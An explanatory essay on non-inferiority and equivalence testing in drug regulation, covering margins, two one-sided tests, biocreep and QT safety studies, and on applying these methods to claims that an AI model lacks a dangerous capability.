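# Non-inferiority and equivalence margins as a way to show that an AI capability is absent

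## Why a failed test for an effect does not show that the effect is absent

A non-inferiority test is used to show that a harmful effect, if any, is smaller than a limit the investigators chose beforehand. An equivalence test is used to rule out large effects in both directions. Medical statisticians developed both because an ordinary significance test can show that two treatments differ but cannot show that they are equally good. Drug regulators now use these methods to approve generic medicines and to check that a new drug does not raise the risk of a side effect by too much.

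People who test AI models face a similar problem. Before a company releases a model, it may want to claim that the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack or help an untrained person produce a pathogen. These are capability-absence claims, meaning claims that a model cannot do a dangerous task, or help people do it, to a degree that matters. The evidence is often a study in which the model failed, or in which people who had the model did about as well as people who did not. How strongly that evidence supports the claim depends on statistical ideas that medical researchers took several decades to absorb.

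### What a superiority test can show

Most clinical trials use a superiority test. The investigators divide the participants at random into two groups, treat one group, and compare the results. They start from the null hypothesis that the treatment has no effect and calculate the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they observed. If the p-value is below 5%, they reject the null hypothesis and call the result statistically significant. The 5% threshold is the significance level, α. It limits the probability of a type I error, which is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true.

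When the p-value is above 5%, the test fails to reject the null hypothesis but does not confirm it. The treatment may have no effect, or it may have a substantial effect that the study was too small to distinguish from chance. Statisticians call the failure to detect a real effect a type II error. The power of a study is the probability that it reaches its intended conclusion when that conclusion is true, so a superiority trial with 80% power for some effect will miss that effect one time in five.

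Suppose that 20 people attempt a difficult laboratory task, ten with an AI model and ten without. Three succeed with the model and two without it, a difference of 10 percentage points. In a second study of the same model, 2,000 people attempt the task, and 300 of 1,000 succeed with the model against 200 of 1,000 without. The estimated difference is again 10 points. But the 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true differences compatible with the data at that level of confidence, runs from about −28 to +48 points in the small study and from about +6 to +14 in the large one. (These figures use the normal approximation, which is rough for groups of ten.) The p-value is about 0.6 in the small study, whose investigators would report no significant difference, and far below 0.001 in the large one. If the model's true effect is 10 points, a 20-person study would fail to detect it more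 than nine times in ten.

Real trials have made this mistake. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995, *British Medical Journal*) describes a comparison of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but recruited only 100. This gave them a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they cared about was real. A test at the 5% level has the same chance of a significant result when there is no difference, so the result could hardly show which was the case. The investigators still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

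Mistakes of this kind can accumulate. Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, for heart attack patients. Only five produced a significant result, and doctors were slow to recognize the treatment's value. When researchers pooled the trials, they found that the drugs cut mortality by 22%.

Mistaking a non-significant result for evidence of no effect can lead people to dismiss a useful treatment. Altman and Bland point out that the same error is more troubling when the effect is a hazard, such as pesticide residues in drinking water or the possible transmission of mad cow disease to people. It is usually reasonable to wait for positive evidence before adopting a new treatment, and a non-significant result leaves patients with the treatment they already had, but waiting for positive evidence of a hazard leaves people exposed. A superiority test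 places the burden of proof on whoever claims there is an effect, which for a hazard is the person raising the alarm.

### Reversing the hypotheses

The remedy is to exchange the two hypotheses. The investigators first fix a margin, written Δ, which is the largest effect that they agree to treat as negligible. If μ is the true size of a harmful effect, they then test

H0: μ ≥ Δ (the effect is at least as large as the margin)

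H1: μ < Δ (the effect is smaller than the margin)

Rejecting the null hypothesis now gives positive evidence that the effect is small. Koobs and Koning (2026) argue against this standard method in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, but they state clearly that it guarantees a probability of at most α of falsely declaring the effect negligible.

An equivalent rule that needs no p-value is to check whether the upper confidence bound lies below Δ. This bound is the largest effect still compatible with the data at the stated confidence level. The two procedures agree because a confidence set consists of exactly those values that the corresponding test would not reject, as Lehmann (1959) proved in *Testing Statistical Hypotheses*. If the bound lies below Δ, the test therefore rejects Δ and every larger effect. Lehmann's examples of quantities that call for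 an upper bound were the toxicity of a drug and the probability of an undesirable event.

With a margin of 15 points, the imaginary 20-person study does not come close to showing that the effect is negligible, because its upper bound is 48 points. The imaginary 2,000-person study has an upper bound of 14 points and passes, even though it found a highly significant effect and the smaller study found no significant effect. The large study's two results are consistent because the model does help people, but by less than 15 points. No calculation on these data can settle whether 15 points is a tolerable amount of help. In medicine, researchers derive margins from past trials and clinical judgement.

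The margin should also be chosen before the results are known, because anyone who has already seen an upper bound of 14 can announce a margin of 15 and pass. The European Medicines Agency, the European Union's drug regulator, requires investigators to specify the margin in advance in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), reasoning that they could not otherwise convince anyone that the data had not guided their choice.

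Power is still the probability of reaching the intended conclusion when it is true, but that conclusion is now that the effect is negligible, and power depends heavily on the margin. If 20% of people succeed without the model and the model adds nothing, a study needs about 150 people in each group to have a 90% chance of excluding an effect of 15 percentage points. This assumes a 2.5% significance level, which corresponds to a 95% interval. Excluding an effect of 5 points takes about 1,350 people in each group, because cutting the margin to a third multiplies the required sample by nine.

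### Equivalence and the two one-sided tests

In a non-inferiority trial, a new treatment must not be worse than an old one by more than the margin Δ, but it may be better by any amount. A generic drug must not differ much from the original in either direction, because delivering much more of the active ingredient into the blood is as unwelcome as delivering much less. The manufacturer therefore has to show that the difference μ satisfies −Δ < μ < Δ. Berger and Hsu (1996) point out in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* that most generic drugs cannot reach the American or European market without this demonstration.

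Koobs and Koning trace the first test of equivalence with a fixed margin to Lehmann's 1959 textbook. The drug industry was slow to adopt it. For years, companies seeking approval in the United States tested the hypothesis that a copied drug and the original had identical average blood levels. W. J. Westlake, a statistician at the drug company Smith, Kline & French, spent years arguing that this hypothesis was "irrelevant to the decision that must be made". Westlake wanted regulators to approve a copy only if the whole confidence interval for the difference fell inside their limits.

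Westlake's 1976 version forced the interval to be symmetric about zero. Kirkwood (1981), in *Bioequivalence Testing*, objected with an example. Suppose the limits are ±10 and the observed difference is 7, with an ordinary 95% interval from 3.5 to 10.5. The copy fails because the interval crosses the upper limit. Westlake's method replaces this interval with one of roughly −9.8 to 9.8, so the copy passes, although the data suggest a real difference in one direction. Westlake's reply contained the principle that survived, which is that a copy whose true difference lies exactly on the limit should have only a small chance of approval, say 5%. An ordinary 90% interval achieves this. By Koobs and Koning's account, Dunnett and Gent in 1977 and Blackwelder in 1982 then framed the problem as a formal hypothesis test with a fixed margin, and regulators adopted that form.

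The standard procedure for the two-sided case is the work of a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, splits the equivalence question into a pair of one-sided questions. Write d for the observed difference and SE for its standard error, which measures the precision of the estimate. The investigator calculates

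t1 = (d + Δ) / SE, to test whether the true difference is above −Δ

t2 = (Δ − d) / SE, to test whether the true difference is below +Δ

and declares equivalence only if both values exceed the usual one-sided cut-off for level α. Two tests at 5% might seem to give a 10% chance of error, but they do not. A difference that is truly too large is too large on one side only, and a false declaration requires the test on that side to fail, which happens at most 5% of the time. The procedure gives the same answer as checking whether the ordinary 1 − 2α confidence interval, 90% when α is 5%, lies wholly between the limits. For trials that compare the clinical effects of two treatments, and not the blood levels of a generic and its original, the European Medicines Agency's draft guideline asks for a 95% interval, which brings the chance of a false declaration down to 2.5%.

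Schuirmann wrote the paper to replace the practice of declaring equivalence when an ordinary test of no difference was non-significant and the study had an estimated 80% power to detect a difference that mattered. In Schuirmann's example, the equivalence limits are ±20 units and the observed difference is 10. With a standard error of 6, the difference is not significant and the estimated power is adequate, so statisticians following this practice would declare equivalence. With a standard error of 2, the same difference is significant, so they would not, even though the estimate is more precise and still well inside the limits. The two one-sided tests correctly give the opposite result in both cases.

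Treating a failed test as evidence of no effect also fails to control the chance of falsely declaring equivalence. Schuirmann calculated that this chance could reach about 6% in a small study and nearly 10% in a moderate one, and that it would approach 20% as studies grew. A report of "no significant difference" is better from a well-powered study than from a tiny one, but neither study tests whether the effect is below the margin.

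### Applying the test to AI models

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do or enable someone to do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recommends that evaluators name the harmful outcome and the actor, then measure what the model adds to the resources the actor already has. A state laboratory and a novice may get very different amounts of help from the same model.

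Evaluators measure two quantities. One is the model's success rate, the share of attempts it completes when it works alone, for instance at breaking into a practice network. The other is uplift, how much better people do a task with the model than without it. Uplift can be a difference or a ratio. In the imaginary studies above, the model raised people's success rate by 10 percentage points, or by a factor of 1.5. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. It also cites a trial with 153 participants in which AI had no significant effect on completing laboratory work.

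Uplift needs a comparison group, and so it fits the clinical pattern directly. A model's own success rate does not need one, but the logic of the margin carries over. The null hypothesis is that the success rate p is at or above the margin. Lehmann's recipe for the upper bound is to find the value of p at which a result as low as the observed one would occur with probability α. If a model fails all of its n attempts, that value solves

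(1 − p)^n = α

With α at 2.5%, 20 failures in 20 attempts give an upper bound of about 17%, so the model could still succeed one time in six. With 2,000 failures in 2,000 attempts, the bound falls to about 0.18%. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, so the bound is too low for a study that repeats one task many times and then generalises to others.

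However, no formula corrects for poor elicitation, the evaluators' term for bringing out a model's best performance. CSIS warns that performance varies substantially with the prompts, tools, surrounding software, time allowed and skill of the user. An upper bound applies to the model as the evaluators elicited it, and a more determined user may get better performance. Clinical statisticians have a related concern, called assay sensitivity, about whether a trial could have detected a difference at all.

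A safety evaluator only needs to rule out an increase in dangerous capability. If a model makes novices worse at producing a pathogen, that is not a security problem, so the evaluator needs no lower limit and the appropriate test is non-inferiority, not equivalence. The closest clinical counterpart is what the European Medicines Agency calls "non-inferior safety", where investigators compare a treatment with another drug, placebo or no treatment to show that it does not cause an unacceptably large increase in the risk of an adverse reaction. In an uplift study, the people without the model are the untreated group, and success at the dangerous task takes the place of the adverse reaction. The unacceptable increase corresponds to the hazard threshold, which is the level of real-world capability at which the expected harm becomes unacceptable, and the margin has to lie below it.

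The reversal also changes which error the significance level limits. In a superiority test of uplift, α limits the chance of concluding that a harmless model helps people. It does not limit the chance of missing a dangerous model, which is low only if the evaluators have made the study large enough. In a non-inferiority test, α limits the chance of calling a dangerous model safe, where "dangerous" means that its effect is at or above the margin. If a model raises the success rate from 20% to 35%, exactly on the 15-point margin, a superiority test with 20 people would find "no significant uplift" nearly nine times in ten. A non-inferiority test at the 2.5% level would pass the same model at most about one time in forty, whatever the size of the study. A small sample now works against the developer, because a study of 20 people would usually fail to clear even a model with no effect. That failure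 would not show that the model was dangerous. Schuirmann says of drugs that fail an equivalence test that the investigators have not shown that the products differ, and that a further study might still establish that they are equivalent.

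## How medicine chooses and defends a margin

A non-inferiority test limits the chance of passing a treatment whose true effect is as bad as the margin or worse. That guarantee is of little use if the margin is too generous, so drug regulators ask companies to justify the margin as well as the result. The European Medicines Agency distinguishes two kinds of justification. The statistical kind shows that any drug that passes would have beaten a placebo, and the clinical kind shows that patients could accept a loss of benefit, or an added risk, as large as the margin.

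Drug safety trials are the closest clinical counterpart to a claim that an AI capability is absent, and their margins need a clinical justification. Regulators developed most of their rules for trials of effectiveness, and the safety rules are easier to judge once the effectiveness rules are clear.

### Working back from a known effect

When an established drug prevents death or irreversible harm, investigators usually cannot justify giving some patients a placebo. They instead compare the new drug with the established one, called the active comparator, and try to show that the new drug is not much worse. They usually want to know whether the new drug works at all. A trial without a placebo group does not measure this, so they must infer it from older trials of the comparator against placebo.

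The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines two quantities for choosing a margin in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). M1 is the entire effect that investigators assume the comparator has in the new trial. M2 is the largest clinically acceptable loss of that effect. A new drug that falls short of the comparator by less than M1 still has some benefit, and if the shortfall is also less than M2, it retains enough of the comparator's benefit to be clinically acceptable. M2 is normally the margin. It can never exceed M1, because a drug that loses more than the comparator's whole effect is worse than a placebo.

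To estimate M1, investigators pool the placebo-controlled trials of the comparator and calculate a 95% confidence interval for its effect. They set M1 at the lower end of that interval because an overestimate could let a worthless drug pass. After the new trial, they calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two drugs and check that it excludes a loss as large as the margin. Statisticians call this the fixed-margin method, or the 95%-95% method after its two intervals.

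The FDA gives the example of reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks that was compared with streptokinase. In pooled placebo-controlled trials, streptokinase lowered mortality by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower bound of 2.1, so M1 was 2.1 points. The FDA decided that a new drug should lose no more than half of this benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in mortality of that size, and the FDA approved the drug.

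The European Medicines Agency works through a more abstract example. Past trials show that the comparator beats placebo by 13 units on some scale, with a 95% interval from 10 to 16. The largest defensible margin is therefore 10. If the investigators choose a margin of 4, the share of the comparator's effect that a passing drug must preserve is at least

(10 − 4) / 10 = 60%

Suppose the new drug then does 5 units better than the comparator, with an interval from −1 to 11. The interval includes a loss of 1 unit but excludes a loss of 4, so the drug passes.

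The alternative is the synthesis method, in which statisticians combine the old and new data in one calculation. They specify the fraction of the effect that the new drug must preserve but never fix a margin in units. The practical difference lies in how the uncertainty adds up. If SE_H is the standard error of the historical estimate and SE_N that of the new trial, the two methods in effect use

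fixed margin: SE_H + SE_N

synthesis: √(SE_H² + SE_N²)

The sum is always larger, so the fixed-margin method is stricter. In the European example, the standard errors are 1.53 and 3.06. The new drug's estimated advantage over placebo is 13 + 5 = 18 units, with an interval from 9.0 to 27.0 by the fixed-margin method and from 11.3 to 24.7 by synthesis. The drug passes by both methods. But if it had been only 1.5 units better than the comparator, with the same precision, it would have met the 60% requirement by synthesis and failed it by the fixed-margin method.

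Industry statisticians objected to much of this when the FDA published a draft of its guidance in 2010. In its *Comments on Draft FDA "Guidance for Industry"*, the European Federation of Statisticians in the Pharmaceutical Industry (EFSPI) called the 95%-95% method overly conservative and recommended the synthesis method. It also wanted the FDA to drop M2. A company that tests its drug against placebo only has to show an effect above zero, and EFSPI saw no reason to require more in a non-inferiority trial. It added that M2 was subjective and that companies with different advisers would arrive at different values.

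The FDA kept M2. It responded to the complaint about a double standard by arguing that investigators leave out the placebo group because denying patients a proven benefit would be wrong, and that approving a drug that loses most of that benefit would be wrong for the same reason. This answers the ethical objection but not the charge of subjectivity, which the FDA concedes by calling M2 a matter of clinical judgement. The FDA compromised on the choice of method: it generally wants the stricter fixed-margin calculation to show that a drug works at all, but accepts synthesis to show that the drug preserves enough of the comparator's effect.

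### When the old effect may no longer hold

Both methods depend on the constancy assumption, which is that the comparator's effect in past studies still holds in the present one. Suppose that, in the European example, better general care has cut the comparator's advantage over placebo from 13 units to 3. A new drug that is 3.5 units worse than the comparator would then be worse than placebo but still within the margin of 4. The new trial might not reveal this, because it has no placebo group.

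Medical practice can change after trials have measured a drug's effect. The FDA gives the example of ACE inhibitors, which repeatedly reduced deaths from heart failure in trials where patients also took diuretics and often digoxin. Doctors have since added beta blockers and spironolactone to the standard treatment, and nobody knows whether ACE inhibitors have the same effect when taken with those drugs.

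Constancy also depends on the scale of measurement. In a hypothetical old trial, treatment failed in 60% of patients on the comparator and 80% on placebo, while in modern patients the rates would be 15% and 20%. The risk ratio is three quarters in both cases, but the difference shrinks from 20 percentage points to 5, so a 20-point margin taken from the old trial would be four times the comparator's whole effect today. Ratios have tended to be more stable than differences in trials of heart drugs, and the FDA switched to ratios for clot-dissolving drugs after noticing that mortality in the placebo groups had fallen.

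Investigators can also reduce M1 to allow for doubts about constancy, a practice statisticians call discounting. The FDA advises against doing this automatically, for instance by always halving M1, and wants each reduction tied to a specific concern and to whatever data exist. But it accepts that the uncertainty is scientific and largely impossible to quantify. The European Medicines Agency notes that the larger standard error in the fixed-margin method gives some protection if constancy fails. Nobody knows how much until the trial is over, however, so investigators may still need to preserve a larger share of the effect. EFSPI's case for synthesis is therefore strongest where the old and new trials are nearly alike.

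The case of ximelagatran, a new anticoagulant that this method rejected, shows why M1 is useful. Its developers compared it with warfarin in patients with an irregular heartbeat. In six earlier trials, patients on warfarin had 0.36 times as many strokes and related events as patients on placebo, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.53. Even at the unfavourable end of that interval, going without warfarin would multiply the event rate by 1.90, which was M1. To preserve half of warfarin's effect, the FDA took the square root of M1, which halves it on a logarithmic scale, and obtained an M2 of 1.38.

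In the new trial, patients on ximelagatran had 1.39 times as many events as patients on warfarin, with an interval from 0.91 to 2.12. The interval includes 1, so a superiority test would have found no significant difference between the drugs. But its upper end is above both M2 and M1, so the investigators could not rule out that ximelagatran was no better than a placebo.

Sometimes no margin is defensible. Six large trials tested whether aspirin prevents death after a heart attack, and in five of them fewer patients died on aspirin. In the sixth and largest, 10.9% of patients died on aspirin and 9.7% on placebo. When the FDA pooled all six, allowing for the variation between them, the interval for the risk ratio ran from 0.69 to 1.08. Because the interval includes 1, which means no effect, there is no M1 from which to set a margin. The FDA concluded that researchers could not use aspirin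 as the comparator in a non-inferiority trial of mortality. It also said they could not drop the largest trial from the analysis without a good clinical or scientific reason.

### Deciding how much loss is acceptable

A trial that uses M1 as its margin can show whether a drug works, but not whether patients should accept it in place of a better one. Large trials of heart drugs now usually set M2 at half of M1. The European Medicines Agency does not accept such a fraction by itself as a clinical justification. If the comparator has a very large effect, losing half of it could seriously harm patients.

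The agency asks companies to discuss earlier trials in the same field, including those where researchers judged a difference of a given size irrelevant. It recommends consulting experts and patient representatives, especially where evidence is sparse. The margin should also be considerably smaller than the effect of the least effective treatment that doctors still accept. Companies should not simply use the "minimal clinically important difference", an established figure in some fields for the smallest change that matters to patients. A difference that is safe to ignore should be smaller than one that barely matters.

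The two agencies differ over whether feasibility should influence the margin. Preserving three quarters of an effect instead of half cuts the margin in half, which requires about four times as many patients. The FDA says that M2 is often half of M1 at least partly because stricter margins would make trials impractically large. The European Medicines Agency considers it "not good practice to define an arbitrary achievable margin" when a trial of feasible size cannot exclude a difference that matters. It wants companies in that position to acknowledge that they cannot demonstrate efficacy to the expected standard.

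The European position is more principled, because the number of patients a company can recruit has no bearing on how much harm those patients should tolerate. The American compromise still has a safeguard, because M2 is smaller than M1, so a drug that meets M2 has also shown, with high confidence, that it beats a placebo. The FDA insists on M1 but allows some latitude on M2, where it might accept proof that a drug preserves 48% of an effect instead of 50%. It allowed more with the cancer drug Xeloda, which was supposed to preserve half of an older treatment's effect on survival. One trial ruled out a loss of more than 39% of that effect, but another could rule out only a loss of more than 90%. The FDA relaxed its criterion because there were two trials, and it also considered the better tumour responses and the close chemical similarity of the drugs. A safety trial has no M1, so nothing else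 in the test protects patients if investigators make the margin too wide.

The agencies also treat a drug's other advantages differently. The FDA may accept a wider M2 for a drug with fewer side effects than its rivals. The European Medicines Agency does not let a company planning a trial justify a wider margin with advantages it only expects the drug to have. It advises companies to show that the drug works and then to demonstrate the advantages separately.

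When there are no placebo-controlled trials, the FDA sometimes accepts a margin based on judgement and old records. For bacterial pneumonia, it used studies of patients treated between 1929 and 1962, some before antibiotics and some after. Between 31% and 82% of untreated patients died, compared with 5% to 17% of treated ones. The highest figure came from only 17 patients, the groups were not randomised, and medical care has improved greatly since. But even the smallest difference between untreated and treated patients was 18 percentage points, with a lower bound of 15. The FDA therefore considers a margin of about 10 points valid for new antibiotics. It would not set a margin this way for a disease from which 40% of patients recover untreated and 55% recover with a drug, because a change in how doctors define the disease could easily produce a difference that small.

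The FDA and the European Medicines Agency both want the margin fixed before the trial, and they are wary of companies that change their aim afterwards. A company whose drug has failed to beat a rival may propose to reinterpret the result as non-inferiority. The European Medicines Agency rarely accepts this, because the company will not have set a suitable margin in advance or planned the trial to the standard that non-inferiority requires. For example, when patients stop taking their medicine, the treatments look more alike, which makes superiority harder to show but can make non-inferiority easier. Changing from non-inferiority to superiority is much less troubling. Investigators who have shown non-inferiority can then test for superiority if they planned to, and the FDA requires no statistical correction when there is one main outcome and one dose.

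In August 2026, the European Medicines Agency still listed its *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) as a draft. The consultation had closed on 31 May. The final version will replace a 2005 guideline on margins.

### Drift across successive comparisons

A drug that passes a non-inferiority trial can become the comparator for the next one, which creates a risk that statisticians call biocreep. Suppose the original drug beats placebo by 10 units and each later drug only has to come within 4 units of the one before it. The second drug could have an effect of 6 units, the third an effect of 2, and the fourth could be 2 units worse than placebo, although each later drug was within the margin.

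Investigators can guard against this by tracing every margin back to placebo and carrying the accumulated uncertainty forward. In the European example, the original drug's effect is 13 units with a lower bound of 10, so the margin for the second drug is 4. Suppose the second drug performs identically to the first in a trial with a standard error of 1.53. Its estimated effect over placebo is still 13, but by the fixed-margin method the lower bound falls to 7, and a margin that preserves 60% of this is 2.8. If a third drug then performs identically to the second in a trial of the same precision, it fails, because the data are compatible with a loss of 3 units, which exceeds the 2.8-unit margin. The investigators would need to run a larger trial or return to the original comparator.

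The FDA followed this principle with tenecteplase, a later clot-dissolving drug that was tested against alteplase. It estimated that alteplase reduced mortality by at least 22% compared with placebo, and required tenecteplase to keep at least half of that reduction. The trial therefore had to rule out a tenecteplase-to-alteplase mortality ratio of 1.14. The upper bound in the trial was 1.104. Multiplying this by alteplase's ratio to placebo of 0.78 gives 0.86, so tenecteplase reduced mortality by at least 14% compared with placebo, if alteplase's effect had stayed the same.

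The likelihood of drift depends on how much worse each new drug really is than its comparator. Suppose each trial in a series has a 90% chance of passing a drug that is as good as its comparator. A drug that is worse by the whole margin passes only one time in 40, so three such losses in a row would occur in about one series in 64,000. A drug that is worse by half the margin passes more than one time in three, so three in a row would occur in about one series in 20. A rapid collapse to a worthless treatment is therefore unlikely, but a gradual loss of effect is plausible. These odds assume well-run trials and constant effects, and a worse drug is more likely to pass if either assumption fails. The FDA's published cases include no example of drift, but the agency chose those cases to teach the method, so they can't be used to estimate how common drift is.

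### Excluding an effect on heart rhythm

Regulators have used a safety margin most systematically for a side effect on the heart's rhythm. Some drugs, including many prescribed for other conditions, delay the heart's electrical recovery after each beat, which appears as a longer QT interval on an electrocardiogram. The delay can lead to torsade de pointes, an abnormal rhythm that sometimes causes sudden death.

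Torsade is so rare that investigators seldom see a case in clinical trials, even with drugs known to cause it. The International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, therefore does not consider an absence of cases enough to dismiss a suspected risk. Its guideline E14, *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), recommends measuring the QT interval instead. The interval is an imperfect indicator of torsade risk, but investigators can measure a small change in it with a modestly sized study.

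The standard design is the "thorough QT study", typically done in healthy volunteers. *Cardiac Safety Investigations* (2015) describes four groups, who receive a normal dose of the new drug, a dose above the normal range, a placebo, or a drug known to lengthen the interval. At each time after dosing, the investigators compare the average interval, corrected for heart rate, on the new drug with that on placebo. The result is negative if the upper bound of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the largest of these differences is below 10 milliseconds.

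ICH based this limit on experience with earlier drugs. Drugs that lengthen the interval by about 5 milliseconds or less do not appear to cause torsade, while those that lengthen it by more than 20 are substantially more likely to. The evidence is inconclusive for drugs between 5 and 20, although some have been linked to dangerous rhythms. ICH set its level of concern at around 5 milliseconds and chose a bound of 10 to give reasonable assurance that the true effect is not much above 5. It acknowledges that nobody knows whether drugs below 5 carry no added risk or a risk too small to detect.

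The test limits errors only for drugs with a true effect of 10 milliseconds or more, which pass at most 5% of the time. If the standard error is 1.5 milliseconds, a drug with a true effect of 7 milliseconds would pass at a single time point nearly two times in three. The study is stricter than this because a drug must pass at every time point, but the test still doesn't guarantee the 5-millisecond level, which is only a target.

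The drug with a known effect, usually the antibiotic moxifloxacin, is the positive control. It shows whether the study could have detected a small change. ICH recommends a control that lengthens the QT interval by about 5 milliseconds, because detecting a much larger effect would not prove that the study could detect one near the level of concern.

The October 2026 edition of the FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* explains how to tell whether the control has worked. The lower bound for its effect must be above zero, which shows that the study can detect some change. The study must also be able to detect a change of about 5 milliseconds. Investigators can show this with a control whose lower bound is above 5 milliseconds, or with one whose estimated effect is close to 5 and whose usual effect is known fairly precisely. In either case, the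 size and timing of the control's effect should resemble what earlier studies found. If the effect is unexpectedly small, the study may also be underestimating the new drug's effect.

Companies can now sometimes leave out the positive control and instead analyse how the QT interval changes with the drug's concentration in the blood, using data from several early trials. The FDA does not require a separate control if the volunteers reached a sufficient multiple, commonly twice, of the highest concentration likely in patients. If such concentrations are unsafe or unattainable, companies can use laboratory and animal evidence of low risk instead. If a company has neither a positive control nor that evidence, regulators are reluctant to conclude that the drug has no effect. An upper bound below 10 milliseconds then supports only the conclusion that the true effect is unlikely to be as large as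 20 milliseconds.

A drug that fails the test can still reach the market. ICH treats a positive result as a reason to monitor patients' hearts more intensively in later trials, not as proof that the drug causes dangerous rhythms. For drugs that cannot go through a standard QT study, the FDA allows a company to argue from the combined evidence that the risk is low, even if the upper bound is 10 milliseconds or more. A strict margin is easier to defend under these rules because a harmless drug that fails the test will need further monitoring but may still be approved.

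### Excluding an added risk of heart disease

The FDA set margins directly on harm to patients in *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), its guidance on the heart risks of new drugs for type 2 diabetes. Until then, companies had collected relatively little evidence on these risks before approval, according to the Pink Sheet's *US FDA Panel Will Reckon With Need For Diabetes Drug CV Risk Assessments* (2018). The guidance set two limits on the ratio of cardiovascular risk with the new drug to the risk without it. Before approval, the upper bound of the ratio's two-sided 95% confidence interval had to be below 1.8. A conclusion that the drug did not unacceptably increase risk required an upper bound below 1.3, which companies could show after approval.

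These limits are based on a judgement about how much added risk is acceptable, not on a comparator's past effect. The European Medicines Agency asks for this kind of justification in such trials. The number of cases a given ratio adds depends on the patients' initial risk. If 2% of patients would have a heart attack or stroke each year without the drug, a ratio of 1.3 adds six cases a year per 1,000 patients, and a ratio of 1.8 adds sixteen. In a group with twice the initial risk, the same ratios add twice as many cases.

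The two-stage design saved time before approval. If a drug does not change the risk, a company needs about 122 heart attacks, strokes or similar events across both groups to have a 90% chance of excluding a risk ratio of 1.8, and about 611 to exclude 1.3. Few people would accept an 80% increase in these events, so the 1.8 limit makes more sense as a temporary screen than as a clinical margin. With 122 events, a drug passes only if its observed ratio is below about 1.26. The company must then exclude 1.3 after approval, and until it does, patients take the drug without that stronger evidence about its risk.

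By October 2018, companies had completed outcome trials for eight diabetes drugs to rule out cardiovascular harm. None identified an increased risk of heart attacks and other events caused by blocked arteries, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes*. Some found a reduced risk, and the FDA approved empagliflozin and liraglutide for lowering cardiovascular risk as well as blood sugar.

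The FDA then asked its advisory committee to assess the value of each part of the 2008 guidance, including both limits, and how far findings for some drugs in a class should count for the others. In March 2020 the FDA announced a draft to replace the 2008 guidance. The draft drops the two limits and puts more weight on how long patients take a drug before approval and on a broader range of safety problems.

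The FDA could relax its demands because companies had collected a large body of reassuring evidence, much of it to meet those demands, so the change does not mean the margins were useless. That evidence is less informative about a drug that works in a new way, which is why the question about drug classes matters.

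## The case for a margin fixed in advance

The clinical method carries over to AI models almost unchanged. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that current evaluations readily show that a model can do something but rarely give rigorous evidence that it cannot do it at a rate that matters for policy. The paper treats a claim that a capability is absent as a one-sided test against a stated success rate, p0. Evaluators run n independent trials, count the k successes, and ask whether they can conclude that the model's true success rate p is below p0.

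For a model working alone, the margin is p0, which evaluators have to derive from the hazard threshold. Some researchers doubt that anyone can defend a single value. The argument for the test holds for any value that evaluators commit to before they see the results.

### The binomial test and the zero-success rule

The null hypothesis, H0, is again that the true rate is at or above the margin. The p-value is the probability of k or fewer successes in n trials if the true rate is exactly p0:

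P = Σ C(n, i) · p0^i · (1 − p0)^(n − i), summed from i = 0 to i = k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to arrange i successes among n trials. If P is at most α, the evaluators reject H0 and may claim that the capability is absent at that margin. A count low enough to pass is even less likely when the true rate is above p0, so the chance of passing any model at or above the margin is at most α. Statisticians call the test exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than the normal approximation, which is unreliable when successes are few.

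If the model never succeeds, only the first term of the sum remains, and the test reduces to the earlier formula for the upper bound after n failures. Solved for n at a 5% significance level, it gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p0)

The zero-success rule requires every trial to fail. At the 5% level, it takes 29 trials for a margin of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Because ln(0.05) is close to −3, the number of trials is approximately 3 divided by the margin, p0. The stricter 2.5% level needs about a quarter more trials.

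### What happens to small studies

If evaluators report a capability as absent whenever they see no successes, a developer that wants a reassuring result does best by testing as little as possible. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would be reported as lacking the capability in 12% of studies with 20 trials, 35% of those with 10 trials, and 59% of those with 5.

With p0 at 10%, none of these studies can show that a model lacks the capability. Ten failures in ten trials give a p-value of 0.35 and an upper confidence bound of 26% on the success rate. The developer has to run at least 29 trials before it can claim the capability is absent, so it has a reason to test more. If a study doesn't support that claim, evaluators should report the question as unresolved.

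Fixing the margin in advance gives developers a better incentive and makes their claims easier to check. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an essay on the reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argues that the companies usually do not explain why their results indicate safety, especially for biological and cyber capabilities. Stating p0 supplies part of that explanation, because readers can see what rate the developer considers negligible, dispute it, and check whether the data exclude it.

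Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their test to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited negative findings are underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The evaluators ran too few trials to have a good chance of showing that the rate was below the threshold, even if it was. This does not mean that the models had the capabilities. The result also depends on which threshold one reads into claims that don't include one. A developer could reply that its claim meant something weaker, but only because it never gave a number.

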